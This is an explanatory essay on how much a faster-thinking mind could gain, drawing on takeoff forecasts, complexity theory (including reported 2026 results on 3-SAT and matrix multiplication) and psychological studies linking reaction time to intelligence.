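# Serial Processing Speed, General Capability and AI Takeoff

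## What serial speed is and why takeoff forecasts depend on it

Serial speed is the number of steps a system completes per second when each step needs the result of the one before. Long division is serial work because each digit of the answer depends on the remainder left by the previous digit. Researchers who study advanced AI ask how much more a mind could do if it went through its steps k times as fast but was otherwise unchanged, starting with the same knowledge and habits of thought. The number k is called the speedup factor, and might be ten or a thousand.

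The question arises because electronics is much faster than nerve tissue. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that digital minds would have components ten million times faster than neurons. *Superintelligence 5*, notes for an online reading group on the book, adds his figure for communication between components, about two million times faster. Neither figure determines k, because the whole mind could speed up far less than its parts. A brain has billions of neurons working at once, and a computer may need a very large number of operations to do what they do together. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland assume that automated AI researchers would work at 50 times human speed. That figure includes some allowance for better coordination and a factor of three for working around the clock. Without the factor of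 three, it is about 17.

### Speed, copies, computation and representation

Speeding up one mind has different effects from adding more copies of it. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one would, depending on how much their individual times vary. It also suggests that a fast system can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well, because it can do the group's jobs in turn and loses nothing to communication. It considers variety as a counterexample, since a group brings different knowledge and approaches, which one fast mind has only if it can change its own approach from one hour to the next.

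Serial speed is also distinct from total computation, which is the number of operations a system performs in any order. In Greenblatt and Lifland's scenario, ten H100s (a type of AI chip) can run one AI researcher at 50 times human speed. The same ten chips could instead run 50 researchers at human speed, on a fifth of a chip each. Both arrangements use the same total computation, but the serial speed is 50 times higher in the first.

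A representation is the set of concepts, evaluations and learned patterns with which a system sees a problem. Someone who knows algebra can solve in three lines a puzzle that someone without it attacks by trial and error, and the difference doesn't come from how fast either of them thinks. In practice, the effects of speed and representation are hard to separate. The psychologist Timothy Salthouse (1996) points out in *The Processing-Speed Theory of Adult Age Differences in Cognition* that computers improved partly because programmers rewrote programs to exploit faster machines and larger memories, not only because the same programs ran faster. Comparing an old computer with a new one therefore mixes speed with representation. A fast mind could also change its representations by spending its extra time on learning, so "nothing else changed" is true only at the moment the speedup begins.

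### Superintelligence and takeoff

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. The definitions here follow the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster (*speed superintelligence* entry). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (*Quality superintelligence* entry). Bostrom explained quality superintelligence by the difference between humans and other animals.

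Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation (a detailed computer simulation of a particular brain) running on fast hardware. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), he says that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is sound, since four hours at that speed equal 40,000 hours of work, or about four and a half years without a break. At a million times human speed, one working day equals roughly a millennium.

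Bostrom thought that each of the three forms of superintelligence would suit different tasks at first, and that any of them could eventually build the others. *Superintelligence 5* describes them as having different "direct reach" but the same "indirect reach". Much of the argument over fast minds is about how long they would take to build the other forms.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Bostrom called it slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test: in a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means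 growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than anything in modern economic history, and it could count as moderate by Bostrom's definition. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued that a slow takeoff was more likely, chiefly because someone will build a slightly worse version of a powerful system before anyone builds the powerful system itself. History gives this view some support. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long, and found only one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough.

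Bostrom's own model of takeoff is a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, writes as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once AI systems do the research, their speed contributes to optimisation power. Forecasters care about serial speed because these systems might work many times faster than the people they replace, and the length of a takeoff depends on how much of that speed turns into progress. Greenblatt guesses that a company with 50 times the serial time, 50 times the staff and only world-class researchers would make algorithmic progress about 20 times as fast. He regards the size of this multiplier as the biggest point of disagreement about whether automated research would greatly speed up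 AI progress.

### What extra speed might buy

A faster mind might reach the same answer sooner, reach a better answer by a fixed deadline, or find an answer the slower mind never would. In most disputes about fast minds, people confuse these three possibilities.

Greater speed brings the same answer sooner almost by definition, at least when the work is all thinking. The thesis written in an afternoon is an example, but we have no reason to think it is better than the one the same mind would have written in four and a half years.

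Whether speed brings a better answer by a deadline depends on the task. A clerk who has added a column of figures and checked the sum gains nothing from another hour, but a chess player can use the hour to look at more continuations and will sometimes find a better move. The size of the improvement has to be measured by experiment, and it may differ between chess, mathematics and running a company.

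The hardest claims to assess are about answers that the slower mind would never reach. With unlimited time and a perfect memory, it would eventually take every step the faster mind takes and reach the same answers. But people die, and they run out of money and patience even sooner. A proof that needs 5,000 years of one person's thought is out of reach for that person, but would take five years at a thousandfold speedup. Other problems can't be solved because the mind lacks the right concepts, and extra steps help with these only if some of them lead to the missing concept.

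In a lecture at Gresham College, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) saw little connection between making a program faster and making it more intelligent. It is reasonable to doubt that speed gives a program new abilities, but this doubt does not affect Bostrom's example, because a mind that does four years of work in an afternoon matters a great deal even if it has no ability that people lack. Wilks also held that enough parallelism can always supply raw speed. This is true of his own case, finding an item in a large memory, because many processors can each check a different part, but it is not true of a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

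### Speed and time as equivalents

Nobody has yet run a human mind at ten times its normal speed, so most of the evidence is indirect and treats extra time as equivalent to extra speed. A mind that completes s steps a second completes sT steps in T seconds. If it ran k times faster, it would complete ksT steps in the same time, as many as the original mind would complete in kT seconds. If only the number of steps matters, both minds reach the same answer. Timed tests, and games in which one side has more time than the other, are therefore evidence about speed.

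People who test chess programs routinely rely on this. CCRL, a volunteer group that publishes ratings of chess programs, needs comparable results from testers with many different computers. When its standard limit was 40 minutes for 40 moves, each tester first timed a fixed benchmark program, which took 48 seconds on the reference machine. A tester whose computer took 55 seconds multiplied 40 by 55/48 and set the clock to 46 minutes. The fastest machine on the group's list at the time took 28 seconds, so it would get 23 minutes. This adjustment was meant to let a program examine a similar number of positions on any machine. CCRL also forbids programs to learn during rated games or think on the opponent's time, which removes two ways a longer clock could help a program beyond giving it more steps.

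The equivalence between more time and more speed is looser for people, most obviously because they tire. Someone with ten times as long for an exam gets tired, whereas an AI system running ten times as fast might not. Over a few hours the effect seems to be modest. *Test length and cognitive fatigue* (2009) reports an experiment in which 239 first-year students sat versions of the SAT, the American college admission test, lasting three and a half, four and a half and five and a half hours. The students felt more tired in the longer sessions, yet their average performance was higher than in the shortest one. But *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* cites consistent findings that people answer questions late in a test less accurately, with less effort and with more guessing. These studies don't cover the larger speedups under discussion. A thousand times a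 one-hour limit is 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work, which is longer than anyone spends sitting a test.

Slow processing can also cause forgetting. Salthouse, who developed a theory of why reasoning and memory decline with age, proposed two ways in which slow processing does harm. In the limited time mechanism, a person runs out of time before finishing the necessary operations, like workers on an assembly line that moves too quickly. Extra time fixes this as well as extra speed would. In the simultaneity mechanism, early results fade before later ones are ready, so the person never has all the pieces in mind at once. Salthouse compares this to juggling, where extra time doesn't help someone whose hands are too slow.

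How much this matters depends on what the speedup covers. If everything in the mind runs k times as fast, including forgetting, the mind loses as much per step as before, and extra speed is still equivalent to extra time. If only processing speeds up, the faster mind can hold more at once and should outperform a person who is only given more time. Salthouse reports that processing slows with age in adults while forgetting proceeds at much the same rate, so younger and older people appear to differ in processing speed but not much in forgetting. An experiment that gave them extra time would therefore understate the value of extra speed.

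Waiting for the outside world biases the comparison in the opposite direction. If an experiment takes a day in the laboratory, a researcher with ten days can run ten in sequence, designing each in light of the last, while a researcher who thinks ten times as fast but has one day can run only one. At Bostrom's speedup of 10,000 times, that day would feel like 27 years. Greenblatt and Lifland have to correct for this in their analogy, which compares a fast AI workforce to a company with 50 years instead of one. Such a company could spend five years training a model on 50,000 chips, but the real AI workforce would have to do the same training in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, if the job can be divided that far. The writer Kevin Kelly, whose objection *Superintelligence 6* summarises, expects slow processes like these to hold back progress however fast the thinking becomes. Amdahl's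 law, a formula from computer engineering, can be used to calculate that limit.

### Units of measurement

Psychologists usually report gains on a test in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. On most IQ scales, one standard deviation is 15 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of one standard deviation moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 84th.

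A correlation describes how closely two measurements go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of one measurement's variation that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation. A correlation between speed and intelligence would not by itself show that speeding someone up makes them more intelligent, because both could depend on something else, such as general health.

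Strength in chess and Go has its own scale, Elo, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a lead of 70 points, 10^(−0.175) is 0.668, and 1/1.668 gives an expected score of 60%. For 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562 and the expected score is 64%. The 400 has a slightly accidental origin, which the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) explains. The US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of player, and Elo wanted a gap of one class to mean an expected score of about 75%. Doubling the 200 gave a round number that came close enough (the exact figure is 76%).

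Every 100 points of rating lead multiplies the higher-rated player's odds by about 1.8, so a 400-point lead makes them ten to one, as Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains. Ratings compare players only within the same pool, so a 100-point lead among chess programs may not mean the same as one among human grandmasters.

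## What theory says extra computing steps can do

Computability theory studies what machines can compute at all, regardless of speed. In 1936 Alan Turing defined computation using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. The time each step takes isn't part of the definition, so a machine that runs a thousand times faster computes exactly the same functions. Turing also proved that no program, however fast it runs, can determine for every possible program whether it will ever stop. A faster computer can follow a program for more steps, but a program still running after a billion steps might stop at the next step or never.

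A faster machine can finish more by a deadline. How much more depends on how quickly the number of steps grows as problems get bigger, which is the subject of computational complexity theory.

### Cost curves

Suppose a problem of size n takes f(n) steps and a machine has time for T steps. The largest problem it can finish has f(n) = T. If the machine runs k times as fast, it has time for kT steps. When the number of steps grows linearly, so that f(n) = cn, the largest size rises from T/c to kT/c, and doubling the speed doubles it. When f(n) = 2^n, the largest size rises from log₂ T to log₂ T + log₂ k, so doubling the speed adds one to it, however large it already was.

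The table shows the size within reach after a speedup, where n is the size within reach before it.

| Steps needed | 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| proportional to n | 2n | 10n | 1,000n |
| proportional to n^(9/4) | 1.36n | 2.8n | 21.5n |
| proportional to n³ | 1.26n | 2.2n | 10n |
| proportional to 2^(n/2) | n + 2 | n + 6.6 | n + 20 |
| proportional to 2^n | n + 1 | n + 3.3 | n + 10 |

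Each of these curves describes a well-known problem. One example of linear time is finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Khanna, Putterman and Song have found a linear-time method that doesn't rely on random choices. The best earlier method of that kind was very slightly slower than linear.

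Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers (matrices) takes about n³ steps by the method taught in school. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts that Google DeepMind lowered the exponent to about 2.371 in August 2026 and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. In November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the best possible for arithmetic circuits, which are fixed arrangements of additions and multiplications. At n = 10,000, going from n³ to n^(9/4) steps is equivalent to a thousandfold speedup, ignoring constant factors, and the gain is greater for larger matrices. With the exponent at its minimum, any further gain has to come from smaller constant factors or better hardware.

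The exponential rows describe Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a given total, and the Traveling Salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of n cities. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that the best known algorithms take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for Subset Sum and 2^n for Traveling Salesman. A computer that can solve Traveling Salesman for at most 40 cities in a day could solve it for 50 if it ran a thousand times faster.

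Extra speed helps even less with some searches. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. If Facebook has three billion users, there are about ten million times as many groups of 301 as groups of 300. A machine with just enough time to try every group of 300 would therefore need to be about ten million times faster to do the same for groups of 301.

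### Looking ahead in a game

The same arithmetic applies to a chess program that works through possible continuations. If every position offers b moves, there are b positions after one move, b² after two and b^d after d, counting each player's move separately. A program with time to examine N positions reaches the depth d at which b^d = N:

d = log N / log b

Doubling the speed replaces N with 2N, and the depth becomes

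log 2N / log b = d + log 2 / log b

A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so a program that examines every continuation has to run about 35 times as fast to look one move further ahead in the same time. Doubling its speed adds about a fifth of a move (log 2 / log 35 ≈ 0.195).

Chess programs don't examine every continuation, because many can't affect the choice of move. Suppose a program has found a move that leads to an even game at worst. It then finds that a second move allows a reply that wins the opponent a rook for nothing. The second move is already worse than the first, so the program can skip the other replies to it. This method, alpha-beta pruning, gives exactly the same answer as the full search. If the program always tries the best moves first, the number of positions falls from about b^d to about b^(d/2). The effective branching factor, which is the factor by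 which the search grows with each extra move of depth, is then √35, or about 5.9, and doubling the speed adds about 0.4 of a move. If more selective pruning brought the effective branching factor down to 2, doubling the speed would add a whole move.

If each search can examine a billion positions, the full search reaches a depth of 5.8 moves, ideal alpha-beta reaches 11.7, and a search with b = 2 reaches 29.9. The full search would have to run a billion times faster to match alpha-beta's depth. A speedup also adds more depth when pruning is better. Running a thousand times faster adds 1.9 moves to the full search, 3.9 to ideal alpha-beta and 10 when b = 2. Because the benefit of speed depends on the algorithm, it is hard to separate how much each contributes to a program's strength.

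Judgement also affects the branching factor. Alpha-beta saves the most work when the program tries good moves first, which requires some idea of which moves are good before searching them. A better representation of chess therefore lets the program look further ahead at the same speed. The formula gives only search depth, and the number of Elo points that an extra move of depth adds can be measured only in actual games.

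### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together. Each condition involves three variables and is met if at least one of them has the right value, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The number of ways to set n variables is 2^n, or about 10^15 for 50 variables. Programmers can translate many scheduling and design problems into this form.

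Beame (2024) wrote in *CSE 599I Course Notes* that after more than 50 years of work, the best algorithms for such problems were still exponential in the worst case and barely improved on brute force. Researchers have, however, lowered the base of the exponential. MIT's lecture notes *Fine-Grained Algorithms and Complexity* (2018) describe a randomised algorithm that takes about 1.5^t steps on a formula with t three-part conditions. This grows more slowly than 2^t but is still exponential, so doubling the speed lets the algorithm handle only 1.7 more conditions in the same time, and a thousandfold speedup lets it handle 17 more.

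In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If this conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is true, no speedup can remove the exponential growth. A machine that is k times faster cuts the running time to 2^(cn)/k, which equals 2^(cn − log₂ k). The constant c stays the same, so the machine can handle only a fixed number of extra variables in the same time, as in the exponential rows of the table.

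The hypothesis turned out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately published algorithms whose running time is subexponential, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. In OpenAI's version, as Fortnow's October post in Computational Complexity gives it, the exponent is at most a constant times

n log log n / √(log n)

When n is large, doubling it slightly less than doubles this exponent. Each doubling of speed therefore adds more variables the larger the problem already is, whereas on an exponential curve it would add the same number every time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) proves a result of the same kind, and its algorithm also counts how many settings of the variables meet all the conditions. An internal Claude model found the core of the result with 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output and no human input.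 In that sense, computing steps did produce the better curve, because the model used them to look for a method instead of to solve formulas. A fast mind could use its extra steps in the same way.

The new algorithm won't help anyone with a formula of realistic size, although a faster machine still would. An asymptotic result describes what happens as n grows without limit, and the improvement may begin only at sizes that never occur in practice. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the main bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the formula). That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

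The programs people use in practice for such problems rely on conflict-driven clause learning. When a partial setting of the variables leads to a contradiction, the program works out which choices caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm will never beat this approach. According to the MIT lecture notes, solvers often handle practical formulas very efficiently, although they still fail on some. The worst-case curve was therefore a poor guide to everyday performance even while the hypothesis stood.

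The refutation doesn't extend to every hard problem either. Translating Subset Sum or Traveling Salesman into 3-SAT creates so many extra variables that the gain disappears, so as far as anyone knows, solving them still takes an exponential number of steps. Nobody has proved that it must, though a strong enough negative answer to the P versus NP question would imply it. That question asks whether a computer can solve every problem in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n) if it can check the problem's solutions in polynomial time. Proving only that the answer is no would still leave room for subexponential algorithms like the new one. Aaronson lowered his confidence that the answer is no from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% when the two companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in November.

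### Problems that more processors can't speed up

Many slow processors can split up an exhaustive search, such as testing every setting of a 3-SAT formula, and finish about as soon as one fast processor would. The theoretical case for serial speed comes from problems that don't divide up this way.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to introduce these problems. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in many of the blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. Many easy puzzles may take the same total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

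Theorists distinguish a computation's width, the number of operations that can run side by side, from its depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding a million numbers has little depth, because half a million processors can add them in pairs, a quarter of a million can then add the results in pairs, and so on until one total remains after 20 rounds.

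The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NC contains the problems in P that parallel machines can solve quickly, using a polynomial number of processors and a depth that grows only as a power of log n. TC⁰ is narrower still because its depth must stay constant regardless of input size, though a single gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Liu and colleagues use the class TC, which allows these majority gates at the same depths as NC and contains exactly the same problems. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC.

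One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours, which makes eight cases. Nobody knows a general way to find the state of a cell in row N that is much quicker than computing the rows in order. With one processor per cell, each row takes one step, and any extra processors go unused. A machine k times as fast, with enough processors for the wider rows, would reach row kN in the time the original machine took to reach row N. The return to serial speed is therefore linear here, as in the top row of the table.

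Another example from physics is predicting the motion of billiard balls. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that balls bouncing off walls and each other can carry out any computation, so predicting where they will be after a given time is, in general, as hard as running an arbitrary program for that long. Liu and colleagues add sequential decisions, where each situation depends on earlier actions, and mathematical questions, where each quantity depends on quantities worked out before it.

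These examples are not equally well supported. Theorists have proved that some problems, including predicting many cellular automata such as Rule 110, are P-complete, which means that every problem in P can be efficiently translated into them. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is finding the output of a given network of logic gates. A fast parallel algorithm for any P-complete problem would give one for every problem in P. Liu and colleagues assume that this is impossible, that is, that NC is smaller than P. The assumption is widely held but unproved, and without it nobody can say that any problem in P is inherently serial.

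Liu and colleagues prove that in some specially constructed decision problems, any policy close to the best one is inherently serial. Their argument about mathematics is weaker. They observe that solutions to school problems resemble an arithmetic version of the circuit value problem, and conclude that answering such questions is "likely" inherently serial. But school problems need only a short chain of steps, and resembling the hardest cases doesn't show that typical questions are hard in the same way.

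Extra processors can replace serial steps, but only in enormous numbers. A machine could guess a whole chain of states and check all the links at once, instead of computing the states one after another. The number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the chain. With two possibilities at each step, a chain of 100 steps would take about 10^30 guesses.

The distinction also applies to neural networks. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has a fixed number of layers, and earlier proofs show that a single pass through it is in TC⁰ if its numbers have limited precision. When a model writes out its reasoning, each new token depends on the ones before, which adds depth. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (Keiblinger, 2025) introduces a task in which depth is hard to avoid, because the model must follow a list of instructions where the result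 of one determines whether the next is carried out or skipped. Transformers that answered without writing out their reasoning became abruptly less accurate as the required depth grew. A single-layer LSTM, an older type of network that processes its input one item at a time, kept working on considerably longer lists.

AI hardware has improved mostly by doing more operations at once. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in machine learning to this parallelism, but argue that future systems will also need processors that finish each step sooner. The first section's comparison of one AI researcher at 50 times human speed with 50 researchers at human speed involves the same choice between speed and parallelism. The one fast researcher would finish much sooner on an inherently serial problem, while the two arrangements would take about the same time on an exhaustive search.

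Liu and colleagues also note limits to their argument. It concerns the worst case, and a parallel method may handle most cases that come up in practice or give an approximate answer that is good enough. For problems harder than P, the number of operations matters more than their order, so the exponential curves apply again.

### The cost curves of real tasks

Theory can give the return to speed only for tasks with an exact definition. Nobody has a formula for the number of steps it takes to design a good experiment or run a company, and different parts of a single project may gain very different amounts from extra speed.

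Mathematical proof is the closest to an exception, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Finding one by brute force takes exponential time, since the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. In a November post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow recalls that one expected benefit of P equaling NP was an efficient way to find any reasonably short proof. No one has shown that P equals NP, yet in 2026 AI models have been finding proofs of famous problems. They can't be searching all possible texts, so the exponential growth of brute-force search is a poor guide to how much computation these proofs take to find.

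The game-tree formula suggests why estimates for such work could differ so much. Suppose a mathematician's effort grows like b^d, where d is the number of steps in the argument and b reflects the number of plausible next steps at each point. If b is 3, a thousandfold speedup extends the longest argument within reach by about six steps. If good intuition lowers b to 1.1, the same speedup adds about 72. At b = 1 there are no wrong turnings, and the length of the argument grows in proportion to speed. Nobody has measured b for research mathematics, let alone for fields where it is harder to tell whether a step is right. It is also unclear how much of a typical research project has to happen in order, like the rows of Rule 110, and how much a team could divide up like a long sum.

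## Studies correlating reaction time with intelligence

People differ in how quickly they press a button when a signal appears, though no person's brain runs ten times as fast as another's. Psychologists have studied for more than a century whether quicker people are also more intelligent. If they are, and if speed is the reason, these differences are evidence about what a larger speedup might do.

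People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as arithmetic, tend to do well on others, such as vocabulary and puzzles with shapes. The common factor behind these correlations is called general intelligence, or g. *The relationship between mental speed and mental abilities* (Schubert, 2016) reports that different tests typically share 40 to 50% of their variance, which suggests that some property of the whole brain affects them all. In *Clocking the Mind* (2006), the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that this property was speed, and that g arose from the rate at which nerve cell activity oscillates.

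Anderson (2017), in *Binet's Error*, explains the theory linking reaction time to intelligence by comparing the mind to a computer. On a very easy task, everyone runs essentially the same program, but people with faster processors finish sooner. Since all thinking is computation, a faster processor also helps with everything else they do. Anderson points out that the argument fails if people run different programs, because a quick response could then reflect a better method.

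### Reaction time, Hick's law and inspection time

A simple reaction time task has one signal and one response. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, used a small box with a screen and five buttons. Each person rested a finger on the button marked 0 and pressed it as soon as a zero appeared. They did this 20 times, after waits that varied between one and three seconds. The same box measured choice reaction time, the time a person takes to pick the right response among several. For this task, each person rested two fingers of each hand on buttons 1 to 4 and pressed the button for whichever number appeared, over 40 trials.

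Reaction time rises with the number of alternatives in a regular way known as Hick's law:

mean reaction time = a + b log₂ n

Here n is the number of alternatives, a is the time for seeing the signal and moving the finger, and b is the time that each doubling of n adds. The 30-year-olds in Der and Deary's study had an average reaction time of 290 milliseconds with one alternative and 539 with four, so b was about 125 milliseconds. With eight alternatives, the formula predicts about 660 milliseconds.

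If intelligence depends on how fast the brain processes each unit of information, b should predict test scores better than a does. Early results seemed to confirm this, but Der and Deary report that in later work b predicted scores less well than average reaction time did. This may be partly because b is calculated from differences between averages, so it includes the measurement error in each.

The inspection time task removes the need to respond quickly. A person sees two lines for a fraction of a second before a pattern covers them, which stops the eye from extracting more information. The person then says, without hurrying, which line was longer. The experimenter varies the exposure time to find the shortest one at which the person is right about 70% of the time.

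### The size of the correlation

Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The average correlation between measures of speed and intelligence was −0.24, meaning that people with shorter times tended to score higher. The correlation ranged from about −0.22 for simple reaction time to −0.40 when participants had to choose among eight alternatives. A correlation of −0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in test scores, and one of −0.40 for 16%.

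Most of these studies were small. Der and Deary found a median size of 73 among the review's 93 adult samples for reaction time. Many samples also consisted of students, who differ less in ability than the general population, which tends to lower correlations. Der and Deary's own study avoids both problems, with 2,196 people from the Glasgow area in three narrow age groups.

| Age | Average four-choice reaction time | Correlation with test score, simple | Correlation with test score, four-choice | Variation accounted for, four-choice |
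|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 539 ms | −0.27 | −0.44 | 19% |
| 50 | 623 ms | −0.30 | −0.47 | 22% |
| 69 | 729 ms | −0.32 | −0.53 | 28% |

Pooling the three groups strengthens the four-choice correlation to −0.58, stronger than in any single group, because older people were slower and scored lower. Studies that mix ages can therefore overstate the link. The intelligence test may also overstate it, because it allowed ten minutes for 65 questions, or about nine seconds each. A quick person could score higher without being better at any single question.

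Anderson puts the correlation between inspection time and IQ at around 0.5 in the general population, a figure that includes statistical corrections. Across studies with more than 4,100 participants, the measured correlation is −0.30, which accounts for 9% of the variation. It strengthens to −0.51 after correction for unreliable measurement and similar problems.

### Extrapolating to a tenfold speedup

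These correlations come from people whose speeds are all fairly similar. Among the 30-year-olds, the standard deviation of four-choice reaction time was 72 milliseconds. Someone two standard deviations faster than the average of 539 milliseconds took 395 milliseconds, which is only 1.36 times as fast.

A correlation of −0.44 means that a person one standard deviation faster scores 0.44 standard deviations higher on average, or 6.6 points on an IQ scale. Extending this to a tenfold speedup requires assuming either that each millisecond saved adds the same number of points or that each equal percentage reduction does, and the data don't show which is correct. The table applies both rules to the 30-year-olds and generously assumes that speed causes the whole difference in scores.

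| Speedup factor | IQ points gained if equal milliseconds count equally | IQ points gained if equal percentages count equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 13 | 15 |
| 10 | 44 | 114 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 341 |

The two rules give similar results within the range of real people, but at a thousandfold speedup they differ by nearly 300 points. Neither result means much at that speed, because IQ scales only rank people against each other. There are also signs that the relationship is nonlinear. Der and Deary found that simple reaction time was more closely related to intelligence among low scorers than high scorers, and hardly anyone averaged less than about 200 milliseconds, regardless of intelligence.

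The assumption that processing speed affects intelligence test scores is just as uncertain. To test it directly, an experimenter would have to change people's speed, perhaps with a drug such as nicotine, and see whether their scores changed. But a theory of pure speed also makes predictions about the internal structure of the correlations.

### Harder tasks and slower responses

Reaction time correlates more strongly with intelligence on tasks with more alternatives. Measurement error explains some of the difference. When Der and Deary's team tested people twice, the two results correlated at 0.92 for four-choice reaction time but only 0.67 for simple reaction time. Correcting for this error changes the correlation with intelligence at age 30 from −0.27 to about −0.33 for simple reaction time and from −0.44 to about −0.46 for four-choice, so most of the gap remains.

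A speed theorist can explain the rest by pointing out that simple reaction time consists largely of seeing and moving, while a harder task has more mental steps on which a fast processor can save time. Critics have an explanation that fits equally well. According to Anderson, they argued early on that people doing reaction tasks have to solve a problem of control, which is how to go fast without making too many errors. This problem is harder when there are eight alternatives, which makes the task a little more like an intelligence test.

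A person's slowest reaction times generally predict their intelligence best, a pattern called the worst performance rule. Researchers test this by ranking each person's reaction times from fastest to slowest, dividing them into bands and correlating each band with intelligence. Schubert's (2019) *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule* combined 23 datasets with 3,767 participants and found correlations of −0.18 for fast responses, −0.28 for average ones and −0.33 for slow ones.

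A theory of uniform speed doesn't easily explain why people's slowest responses predict intelligence better than their fastest. If one person's brain did everything 10% more slowly than another's, that person's fastest and slowest times would both be 10% longer, and the fast responses should predict intelligence about as well as the slow ones. A natural alternative is that less intelligent people's attention lapses more often, which produces a few very slow responses but doesn't affect the fast ones. Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues, in *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?*, measured lapses in 85 people using their behaviour, their own reports and brain recordings. Controlling for lapses removed the pattern, although most of the individual measures had small effects.

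Der and Deary's data fit the lapse explanation less well. People with inconsistent reaction times scored lower, but mostly because they were also slower on average. After adjustment for average reaction time, inconsistency was unrelated to intelligence in the simple task and only weakly related in the choice task, where the relation disappeared by age 69. Schubert's meta-analysis also found that the worst performance pattern was no stronger for tests of general intelligence than for other tests, which limits what we can learn about g from the worst performance rule.

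### The diffusion model

An average reaction time mixes together several things, including how cautious a person is. The diffusion model separates them. Suppose someone has to decide whether a screen shows more or fewer than 50 asterisks. In the model, noisy evidence moves a running total up and down until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the person gives the corresponding answer. The model has four main parameters:

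- The drift rate (v) is the average rate at which evidence accumulates towards the correct answer.
- The boundary separation (a) is the distance between the two boundaries, and is larger in more cautious people.
- The starting point is nearer one boundary if the person favours that answer in advance.
- The non-decision time covers seeing the stimulus and making the movement.

If the starting point is in the middle and the noise has a standard size of 1, then

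accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−va))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × (1 − e^(−va)) / (1 + e^(−va))

Drift rate accounts for most of the link between reaction time and intelligence. *Decomposing the relationship between mental speed and mental abilities* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2015) cites a correlation of 0.79 between drift rate and reasoning among university students, and correlations of 0.36 to 0.90 across three age groups in another experiment. These correlations are between factors estimated from several tasks at once, which removes much of the measurement error, so they aren't directly comparable with the correlation of −0.24.

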